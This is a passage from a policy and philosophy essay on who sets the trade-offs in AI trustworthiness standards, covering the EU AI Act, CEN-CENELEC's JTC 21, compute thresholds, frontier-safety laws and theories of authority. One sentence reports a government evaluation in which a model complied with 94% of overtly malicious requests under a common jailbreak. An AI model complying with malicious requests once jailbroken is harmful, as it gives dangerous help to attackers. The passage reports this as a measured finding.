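This affects what a committee can settle about trade-offs. A standard for hospital chatbots, for example, might limit the gap in accuracy between groups of patients. Suppliers might accept a limit of 15 percentage points, while patients' groups want 3. Both sides would reject a gap above 15 points, so the committee could adopt that limit, but patients' groups may fear that it would make a gap of 14 look acceptable. It is much easier to agree on a clause requiring each supplier to define and justify an acceptable gap. Consensus therefore tends to produce either a loose limit or none.

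Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, similarly concludes that standards bodies avoid hard normative choices by keeping their texts general. The resulting standards repeat what ethics charters had already said and are too vague for a company to act on.

### Who sits on JTC 21?

The membership is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, identified 143 members. Euronews (2025) reported that 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together about 55% of the total. Civil society made up 9%. The group put academia at 16% in its questions to the European Commission (2025).

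The Commission cites a different count, from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. Without the 24 people from consultancies, companies have 54 of the 143 members, or 38%. If the questionnaire classed most consultants as independents, both counts could be accurate. Which one is more informative depends on whom the consultants work for, and that is hard to find out. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. (The questionnaire may also have missed members who didn't reply.)

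A head count of experts is a poor measure of influence. Gornet interviewed JTC 21 experts and found that those from large companies tend to work in teams, because their employers can afford it. Academics and people from civil society struggled to find the time and money to take part, and were often frustrated. An organisation with one expert can't follow several working groups closely, so it may learn about an important clause only after the others have agreed on it.

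The EU tries to correct for this with grants. For work on standards of every kind, it gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers; €833,000 to ECOS, an environmental coalition; and €366,000 to ETUC. Small Business Standards gets €1.65 million and chairs the working group on risk management and quality management. ANEC has experts in all the working groups. ECOS, the only organisation the EU funds to represent the environment in standards work, has a seat on JTC 21 but seems only to monitor the AI work, according to the Commission.

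### What the standards cover

JTC 21 divides trustworthiness among separate documents and has no standard that combines the dimensions into a score. Even its "trustworthiness framework" now has three parts, on logging (keeping records of what a system does), transparency and human oversight. The table shows the latest stage each had reached, with "pr" marking a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Latest stage |
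|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted in July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | German enquiry closed on 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness framework: logging | Danish consultation closed on 20 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Trustworthiness framework: transparency and human oversight | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Danish consultation closed on 30 July 2026 |
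| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission in July 2026; enquiry due in September |
| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | With the Commission in July 2026; enquiry due in September |
| prEN 18287 | Environmental impact | In development in July 2026 |

Most of these entries come from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) and a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The German dates are from DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July.

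Separate standards work somewhat like separate minimum requirements. A company that wants the presumption of compliance for both cybersecurity and data quality has to meet both standards, and can't make up for failing one by doing very well on the other. How demanding that is depends on whether each standard sets a pass mark or lets the company choose one.

EN 18286 is a standard for a company's internal processes, so it is unlikely to set a numerical limit on, say, leaks of personal data. Standards on bias or accuracy could contain such limits more naturally, but Gornet argues that AI standards shouldn't try to set thresholds. She prefers standards for particular sectors and uses, whose requirements could be specific because the context is known. A single permissible error rate would be hard to justify for both a tool that sorts job applications and one that helps run a power grid.

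The Commission is pressing for more precision. Its criteria for reviewing a standard include wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, the main problems included the level of detail in the technical requirements and how the standards fitted together.

A standard could satisfy both criteria and still leave the value judgment to the company. It might specify exactly how to measure the accuracy gap between two groups of patients and require the company to state in advance what gap it will accept. Two laboratories would get the same result for Alder, and anyone could check it against the stated limit. But companies that chose limits of 3 and 15 points would both conform.

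### The October 2025 shortcut

The standards are late. CEN and CENELEC had until April 2025 to adopt them, and the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the exceptional measures that the two bodies' technical boards agreed on in October 2025 to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

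They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and deal with any comments in the next version of the standard.

That last step changes what an objection can achieve. Normally, a patients' group that objected to a clause on bias could hope to have it changed before publication. Under the shortcut, if enough countries approved the draft, the clause would be published first and reconsidered later, perhaps after companies had built their systems around it. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus.

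CEN and CENELEC reply that the enquiry remains open to everyone and that the measures are temporary. They also had a real problem, because companies were about to face legal duties without standards to help them. That argument became weaker in July 2026, when the EU formally approved delaying the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into other products. EN 18286, the first of the standards to be finished, did go through a formal vote, according to Danish Standards.

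### A specification that gives grades

Some specifications go further than NIST or JTC 21. VDE SPEC 90012, published in 2022 by the German engineering association VDE, rates an AI system on transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. It has four levels, which it calls values, criteria, indicators and observables:

1. Each of the five values, which are dimensions in the sense used here, has several criteria. One criterion for transparency might be how well the developer documents its data.
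2. Each criterion has indicators, which are questions about the system, such as whether the origin of the training data is on record.
3. Each indicator has observables, the possible answers, in order from best to worst.
4. The evaluator picks the answer that fits the system, then works back up through the levels until each value has a grade from A to G, like the energy label on a refrigerator.

The fourth step needs a rule for combining indicator grades. Suppose Alder's answers on three privacy indicators earned an A, an A and an E. Counting A as 1 and E as 5, the mean is 2.3, or roughly a B, while taking the lowest grade gives an E. The specification has to include a rule for this step, but it reports the five resulting grades side by side without merging them or setting a minimum for any of them. A hospital could insist on at least a B for privacy while accepting a D for transparency.

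Such a scale was probably easier to agree on because a VDE SPEC comes from a temporary working group and doesn't need the full consensus that a European standard does. The stakes are also lower, since no law gives special status to a system with an A for fairness.

### Are standards purely technical?

Under a division of labour that dates from 1985, European lawmakers set the essential requirements and standards bodies fill in the technical details. The Commission still describes standardisation as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. It reviews whether a standard meets the legal requirements, but says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that does.

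This works reasonably well when people agree on the goal. If the law requires that lifts not fall, engineers can work out how strong the cables should be, and few passengers will feel that anyone has overruled their values. But if the law requires fairness or an appropriate level of accuracy, whoever turns those words into a test has to decide which groups to compare and how large a gap to tolerate.

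Gornet argues that many normative choices are made at the last stage, in the standards, and that even definitions of technical-looking terms contain value judgments. Her argument is supported by the Commission's decision that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, could not satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. The Commission ruled it unsuitable partly because the standard and the Act define "risk" in fundamentally different ways. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives. The AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company could manage risk in ISO's sense by insuring itself against lawsuits, but the insurance would not protect a patient from getting the wrong dose.

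If standards contain value judgments, are standards bodies fit to make them? In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) argues that they seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Gornet's interviews provide some support for the point about expertise. She found that the AI Act's emphasis on ethics and rights confused the technical specialists, who were also under pressure to deliver on time.

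The Commission defends industry's role in two ways. Companies have much of the detailed technical knowledge needed to write a usable standard. They are also the main users of the standards, so it is reasonable for them to take part. The first argument supports letting a supplier's engineer explain how much it would cost to narrow Alder's accuracy gap from 6 points to 3, but not giving the engineer a special say in whether the improvement is worth the cost. The second argument doesn't account for patients, who don't use the standard but are affected by the gap it permits.

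### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests.

The group relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in the disclosure of such standards, which people usually had to buy. The group reasoned that if the public has a right to read the finished standards, it should also be able to see who wrote them.

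The Commission answered that a draft standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, so the judgment on disclosure doesn't cover drafts, agendas or minutes. It also argued that releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings that isn't in the official minutes may not reveal other participants' identity or affiliation without their consent.

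The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, and with them much of the committee's technical knowledge. This is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but not to disclosing them, since a consultant could name their clients and still take part.

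Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, pointed out in a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to minutes, agendas and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

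The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her decision of 25 November 2026, which found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, was working to involve civil society more, and meaningfully reviewed the standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested how.

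The decision is about how the Commission supervises the process. It doesn't establish that JTC 21 is the right body to decide how much unfairness a hospital chatbot may have. The strongest defense of JTC 21's role is that it doesn't make the final decision. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to one after it has been cited. These checks would catch a standard that fell short of the law. They are less useful for choosing between a gap of 3 points and one of 15 when the law is vague enough to permit both.

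## What do regulators decide, and what do they leave to others?

Lawmakers rarely use their power to settle a trade-off between dimensions for everyone. They tend to require an "appropriate" or "acceptable" result and leave others to work out the figure. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the question of how accurate a system must be passes from the legislature through several other bodies to the company that makes the product.

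### From "appropriate" to a number

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". These systems include many medical devices and tools for sorting job applications. Under Article 9, the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, has to test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't specify who judges it. The provider also has to strike "an appropriate balance" in meeting the Act's requirements, which is the closest these articles come to weighting the dimensions. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, still contains all of this wording.

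The judgment moves down in five steps:

1. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose the word "appropriate".
2. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards. Its request defined accuracy as a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, and told them to consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
3. CEN and CENELEC write the standards, by consensus and well behind schedule.
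4. The provider picks the metrics and thresholds, records its reasons in a technical file, and states the accuracy in the instructions for use.
5. National authorities can inspect the file and fine the provider if the system breaks the rules.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, expect the standards to prescribe a procedure and leave the hard choices to providers and, ultimately, to the authorities. Their example is software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Suppose a provider tests two detectors on 100,000 moles, of which 200 are melanomas.

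| | Melanomas found | Melanomas missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 190 | 10 | 4,990 | 95.0% |
| Detector B | 120 | 80 | 420 | 99.5% |
| Calling every mole harmless | 0 | 200 | 0 | 99.8% |

The useless method in the last row is the most accurate, because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. If one missed cancer is as bad as *U* false alarms, detector A is better when

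10*U* + 4,990 < 80*U* + 420

or when *U* is above about 65. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that using any such *U* assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which some people reject.

The provider could instead report an F-score, which combines the share of melanomas found with the share of alarms that are correct. A setting, β, controls how much more the first share counts. The two detectors tie when β is about 6.1, but hardly anyone could tell from that figure how many false alarms are being treated as equal to one missed cancer. For this reason, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues prefer separate metrics to a composite. The Act requires the technical file to give accuracy for particular groups of people, but doesn't explicitly require providers to report each metric separately.

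Fixing the threshold in advance stops a provider from lowering it after a bad result, but the provider can still set it low from the start. The threshold has to suit the system's intended purpose, and the provider defines that too. A detector that replaces a dermatologist should arguably do better than dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a family doctor might be acceptable with a lower score. A company whose detector isn't good enough to replace a dermatologist can sometimes describe it as a supplement instead.

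Outside checks are limited. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, such as education and law enforcement, and providers assess their own systems in all of them except biometrics. Product law determines who assesses AI in products such as medical devices, and a melanoma detector would probably need approval from an outside body.

The European Commission explains that a provider who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, which shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. But the presumption applies only as far as the standard covers the legal requirement. Suppose a standard requires providers to choose and justify a limit on the accuracy gap between groups of patients, and a provider chooses 15 percentage points. An authority could argue that the standard covers how to choose a limit but not whether 15 points is appropriate. Until a court decides such a case, neither side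 can be sure who is right.

### When the rules start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law cites late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

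*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), explains that the Commission originally proposed starting the rules six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other aids were ready. The dates now in force would have been the latest possible ones. A slow standards committee could therefore have delayed a law that Parliament had passed. The final version has fixed dates, so the legislature kept the decision about when the rules start.

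Postponement is itself a trade-off between savings for businesses and protection for patients. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but it did no separate impact assessment, saying the amendments were "technical in nature". The European consumer organisation BEUC objected that the proposals went far beyond targeted changes. Companies can estimate their savings much more easily than patients can estimate what they lose by going without the protection for sixteen months or more.

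The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product law protects people well enough that some of the AI Act's requirements can be limited. If Alder counts as a medical device, the Commission may have to decide whether medical-device law protects patients from unequal treatment as effectively as the Act does.

### Are harmonised standards private documents?

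The two judgments that Corporate Europe Observatory cited to the Ombudsman make it hard to argue that CEN and CENELEC standards need no more public authority than a trade association's advice, even though both bodies are private and their standards are voluntary.

*James Elliott Construction* (2016) began when floors and ceilings cracked in a Dublin youth centre. The builder had used crushed rock that contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the European standard for such rock. The Court held that it could, because the standard was part of EU law. A private body had written it, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and published its reference in the Official Journal, after which the standard had legal effects. But the Court also held that meeting the standard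 didn't prove that the rock was fit for purpose under Irish sales law.

*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) began when two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused, saying disclosure would harm commercial interests, including copyright. The Court overturned the refusal because people need to be able to find out what the law requires of them and of others. Following the standards is voluntary only in a narrow sense, because companies that prove compliance another way lose the presumption that they comply and have to make the whole case themselves.

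The judgments help less when a standard leaves the provider to set the limit. The public can now ask to see the standard, but the provider's chosen limit may be in the technical file, which the provider keeps for the authorities. A patient could read the clause requiring Alder's supplier to set an acceptable accuracy gap but be unable to find out that the supplier had accepted a gap of 15 points.

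The judgments also don't settle whether standards bodies are fit to make the decisions left to them. Davis and Schmidt (2025) report similar doubts about these bodies' legitimacy in *Standardised bias?*. But they accept that lawmakers had good reasons to rely on standards, including expertise and legal certainty, and that a better solution is hard to find.

The Act's one alternative is Article 41, which lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications" if the standards are late, don't fulfil its request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights, and no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable time. A provider that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity. The Commission could therefore set a limit on accuracy gaps itself, and would then have to defend the figure publicly.

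### A number the legislature did set

The Act is much more exact about large general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model whose training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

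The Act uses a computation threshold because, according to its preamble, the amount of computation used in training reasonably approximates what a model can do. Developers can also estimate it before training starts. A developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption by arguing that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other evidence, such as its number of users. It can also change the threshold as technology improves, unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Omnibus did not change Article 51.

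Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relation between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 illustrates the problem. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each active parameter and each token (a piece of text) in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

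6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

or about a third of the threshold, for a model that competed with the best of its time. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend such thresholds as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, not as a measure of how dangerous they are. Since the EU's threshold is rebuttable and the Commission can add models, it fits that description fairly well.

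Lawmakers can set a compute threshold like this one without deciding how much privacy or fairness to give up for a gain in safety. They still have to judge how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer dangerous models. California set its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher.

### Companies that define acceptable risk

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) mostly lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable from models above the EU threshold. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, with comments from companies and civil society. Every signatory has to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer defines measurable risk levels, explains which are acceptable, and adds a safety margin. If a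 risk isn't acceptable by those criteria, the developer must reduce it before releasing the model.

Two developers could thus test equally dangerous models, and one could release its model while the other held back. The Code requires them to justify their criteria, and the Commission's AI Office can question the justification. But the office would be reviewing criteria that the company had set itself, which is easier for the company than having to meet someone else's.

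The Code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. It is voluntary, and following it gives no presumption of compliance, as the European Parliament and Council explain in the Omnibus. They removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the assessment. Developers may rely on a code found adequate, and those that don't sign must show compliance another way.

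American states have taken a similar approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The legislature defined a catastrophe as, roughly, an incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The developer decides which capabilities would create that risk and what to do about them. It can change its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons. This makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company can limit its obligations under the framework by promising little.

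From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, adds yearly independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in a state law (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor can determine whether a developer followed its framework, but that doesn't establish whether the framework accepts too much risk.

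The three laws focus on severe harm from the most advanced models. Unfair treatment of Alder's patients would fall outside California's definition of catastrophe, no matter how many hospitals used the chatbot. Other laws may protect those patients, but a developer can comply with its framework under SB 53 without giving fairness any weight.

### Federal decisions without published criteria

The US federal government has intervened more directly. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an article published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes a June executive order that called for developers to voluntarily give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw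 its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article concludes that the result works like a licensing system.

In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy may be justified, because if the exact tests for help with cyberattacks were published, developers could train for them and attackers could learn what to try. But the government could keep its test questions secret and still publish the dimensions, the pass marks and the reasons for them. Without those, neither developers nor voters can tell whether officials held up a model because of a security flaw or for an unrelated reason.

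An earlier federal evaluation did disclose what it measured. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated these narratives four times as often. On security, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

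The dimension on narratives came from the same AI Action Plan that directed NIST to remove misinformation from its risk framework. The plan also called for evaluating Chinese models for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The US government thus dropped the general topic of misinformation from one list and added a specific case of it to another. The evaluation did not score models for agreement with the American government's narratives.

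This doesn't make the measurements wrong. Someone using a chatbot to learn about Taiwan has good reason to ask whether it repeats a government's propaganda, and an American agency may reasonably care more about a rival state's influence than about its own government's. But a user in Brazil or Kenya might want scores for both governments' narratives. CAISI's expertise supports the finding that DeepSeek's models repeated more of these narratives, while the decision to look for only one government's narratives rests on the authority of officials elected only by Americans.

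### How strong is the regulator's claim?

Regulators are subject to three checks that private evaluators usually are not: voters can remove the people who made the law, public bodies generally have to give reasons for their decisions, and courts can strike down decisions that exceed the law. These checks are good grounds for accepting a trade-off that one would not have chosen, but only if the regulator made that trade-off. Members of the European Parliament voted for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so a supplier who accepts a 15-point gap can't claim that they voted for that figure.

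The legislature may reply that its decision to delegate was also democratic. It had practical reasons to delegate, too. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think uniform thresholds can't work because high-risk uses are too varied. A parliament also can't reopen the law whenever a test improves.

That reply justifies letting somebody else choose the figure, but the case for letting the provider choose it is weaker. The provider knows the system best, but it pays for improvements while patients suffer most of the errors. It therefore has a stake in how the cost formula for pass marks weighs a false pass against a false fail. The EU treaties also let the legislature delegate only "non-essential" elements of a law to the Commission. If the acceptable gap between groups of patients is an essential element, the Commission could not set it under that power, so it is odd that a company may set it.

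Lawmakers rank values themselves when they agree strongly enough. The Omnibus bans AI systems intended to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban sets a minimum standard. Officials and courts will still have to decide what counts as "reasonable", but they start from a clear judgment about which interest comes first.

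Regulators also have options between setting one figure for every system and setting none. A legislature or the Commission could set the widest acceptable gap for one kind of medical device and let providers choose anything stricter. Or it could specify who has to take part in the choice. Either option would take more work than writing "appropriate", and people who disagreed with the result would know who was responsible for it.

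### Declaring the weights

A more modest reform is to make providers disclose the choices they already make. Ferrario (2026) proposes this in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, as part of an account of when an updated AI system becomes a new one. Under the Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Ferrario would have providers combine dimensions such as accuracy, safety and fairness into a trustworthiness level. Small changes in one score wouldn't trigger a reassessment, but a fall to a lower level could.

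Ferrario accepts that the weights depend on the setting and on whoever designs the score. Providers should therefore declare and justify them in a standard format, along with the metrics, test data, pass marks, aggregation rule and known trade-offs. Later checks would have to use the same aggregation rule. Authorities could then compare providers, and a provider couldn't quietly change the weights to hide a decline.

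Ferrario's composite score is compatible with the separate metrics that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues prefer if providers publish both. The two proposals conflict over what should trigger action. Ferrario would tolerate a temporary fall on one dimension if the others stayed high, and compares the composite to Euro NCAP's star ratings for cars. But those ratings also set minimum scores for separate areas of safety, so a car can't earn five stars on its total alone. A trustworthiness level would need similar minimum scores to protect groups, because gains for other people could otherwise offset a group's losses.

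For example, suppose an update to Alder raises its safety score from 92 to 97 but lowers its fairness score from 70 to 60, because the accuracy gap for patients who write in poor English grows from 6 percentage points to 8. With 40% of the weight on safety and 20% on fairness, the composite stays at 83.8, so the update wouldn't count as a change under a rule based only on the composite. Declaring the weights wouldn't give the supplier the right to choose them, but it would let an authority see that the safety gain had offset the fairness loss and ask the supplier to justify the larger gap for those patients.

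## What could give anyone the right to set the weights?

An evaluator who decides for other people how to weigh safety against privacy could defend that choice by appealing to expertise, those people's consent, public opinion, the involvement of the people at risk, or a fair procedure. Political philosophers have examined all five as possible justifications for government. None of them alone justifies every choice in a trustworthiness score, and how much justification a score needs depends on how people use it.

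### Expertise

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks why anyone should subject their will to somebody else's. His answer, the "service conception", is that authorities have to help the people they direct. Someone normally has authority over other people if those people would act better on the reasons they already have by following that person's directives than by working things out alone. Raz adds that getting the answer right must matter more, on that question, than deciding for oneself. A pilot directing a ship's captain through a narrow channel meets both conditions. Someone looking for a husband might do better by obeying a matchmaker, but has good reason to make the choice themselves.

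Alder's hospital could benefit from this kind of authority. In the earlier example, a point of safety prevented two dosing errors a year and a point of privacy prevented ten leaks. Managers who think one dosing error is as bad as ten leaks might still give the two dimensions equal weights, because they care about both. If they followed the advice of researchers who had counted the harms and recommended giving safety twice the weight, they would act better on reasons they already had.

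But the researchers' expertise would cover only the number of harms, not how bad each one is. Similarly, an engineer who has spent a career making models robust to typing errors can tell the hospital how much privacy it would lose by gaining five points of robustness, but that work doesn't teach the engineer how much patients should mind the loss.

Even someone who did know how much they should mind would face an objection from the philosopher David Estlund in *Democratic Authority* (2007). Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what ought to be done, but he denies that this gives them a right to rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the inference from knowing better to having a right to rule the expert/boss fallacy.

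The inference needs a further principle, and the obvious one is that whoever knows best may rule. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, published as Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund points out that this would entitle Catholics to rule everyone else if Catholic doctrine were true. He suggests that a claim to expertise supports political authority only if it is acceptable from a wide range of reasonable points of view, which may be mistaken but not crazy or vicious. He doubts that any claim to superior moral knowledge would meet this standard. Researchers can check whether educated people's opinions merely reflect their race, class, gender or religion, but education may also be correlated with some other trait that distorts moral judgment and that nobody has thought to check. Patients could reasonably suspect the same of AI researchers, who are unlikely to have so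 much trouble seeing a doctor that they depend on a chatbot instead.

Daniel Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, notes that critics have questioned whether anyone can draw a principled line between the views that count and those that don't. His own argument against rule by experts avoids this problem. An expert's authority is supposed to make up for other people's unreliable judgment, so it is useful only if they can identify the expert more reliably than they could answer the original question. A hospital can often identify experts on robustness by comparing a laboratory's earlier predictions with what happened on the wards. It has no such record for judgments about how serious a leak is, so its managers would probably pick the expert whose priorities seemed right to them, and would still be relying on their own judgment.

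Raz also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Without it, an evaluator could have authority over a hospital even if the hospital had no way of knowing that. This seems odd for a rating, because its readers have to decide which of several competing evaluators to believe.

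In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Stephen Darwall (2011) makes the more basic objection that Raz offers reasons of the wrong kind. Suppose the hospital would save money by doing whatever a shrewd accountant told it. It would have a good reason to follow her instructions, but if it ignored them, she would have no grounds to complain that it had defied her. An evaluator with a perfect record would be in the same position. Hospitals would be foolish to ignore its weights, but they wouldn't owe it obedience.

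Expertise can still limit who sets the weights. The philosopher Jason Brennan, quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, agrees with Estlund that a nutritionist may not force a diet on anyone, however healthy it is. He instead bases his case for giving knowledgeable people more political power on the principle that ignorance or incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others. Applied to ratings, this principle would rule out a committee whose members didn't know that rescaling a dimension changes its effective weight, but it wouldn't help us choose between two competent committees that disagreed about privacy.

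Viehoff distinguishes two claims. One is that people should obey experts because they are experts. The other is that experts should fill a post whose authority comes from somewhere else, as when a legislature creates a medicines agency and staffs it with pharmacologists. He rejects the first claim for politics and thinks this also undermines the best argument for the second, but he allows institutions to consider expertise when they choose officials. On this view, the Future of Life Institute had good reason to appoint its seven reviewers for their knowledge, but any right to impose their priorities on others would have to come from something other than that knowledge.

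### Consent

Estlund remarks that nothing could be stupider than holding a vote on life-and-death medical decisions, but he adds that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from medical knowledge. Consent could give a rating authority too. Alder's hospital, knowing how a named laboratory weights the dimensions, might sign a contract with the supplier to renew the chatbot only while it keeps a B from that laboratory. Neither the hospital nor the supplier could later complain that the weights were somebody else's.

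Most users of ratings have agreed to much less. John Locke thought that people consent to a government merely by enjoying its benefits. Estlund replies that people could then consent without realising it, when the purpose of requiring consent is to let them decide whether to be under an authority. By the same argument, a nurse who picks the top model on a leaderboard hasn't agreed to the leaderboard's weights if she doesn't know it has any.

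Consent also doesn't cover third parties. The hospital may have agreed to the laboratory's weights, but its patients haven't, and neither has a job applicant whose CV a recruiter feeds into a highly rated chatbot. A defender could answer that the hospital acts for its patients, as it does when it chooses an X-ray machine. That is fair if patients can go elsewhere or if the managers have to listen to their complaints. It doesn't apply to someone who arrives by ambulance, and the recruiter doesn't act for the applicant.

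Estlund offers another way to fill the gap, which he calls normative consent. He imagines a flight attendant who, after a crash, orders a passenger to help the injured. The passenger would be wrong to refuse, so in Estlund's view a refusal has no effect and the passenger has a duty to obey. Similarly, a supplier would be wrong to refuse a rule against recommending lethal doses, so its refusal would have no effect. But someone who wants privacy to have 30% of the weight does nothing wrong by refusing 20%. Normative consent could therefore support a few minimum requirements but hardly ever a particular weight.

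### The public's values

In *Democratic Values*, the philosopher Andrew Schroeder asks whose values scientists should use when they have to choose some. He begins with the Global Burden of Disease Study, which in 1996 attributed 10.5% of the world's disease burden to psychiatric conditions. Its scientists had given less weight to future losses of health than to present ones, and more weight to losses in middle age than to those in childhood or old age. Without these two adjustments, the figure was 5.6%. Schroeder considers both adjustments defensible, but the medical data didn't require either.

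The usual remedy is for scientists to disclose their value choices. Schroeder thinks this often gives readers only a reason for distrust, because they can't work out what other choices would have produced. He counted more than ten interacting value choices that had non-trivial effects on the disease study. A reader who dislikes one of the scales in Alder's composite score would have the same difficulty, because the effect of changing that scale depends on the weights and pass marks. Readers could instead look for evaluators who share their values. Schroeder objects that this takes time and education, and that each political camp might end up with its own science.

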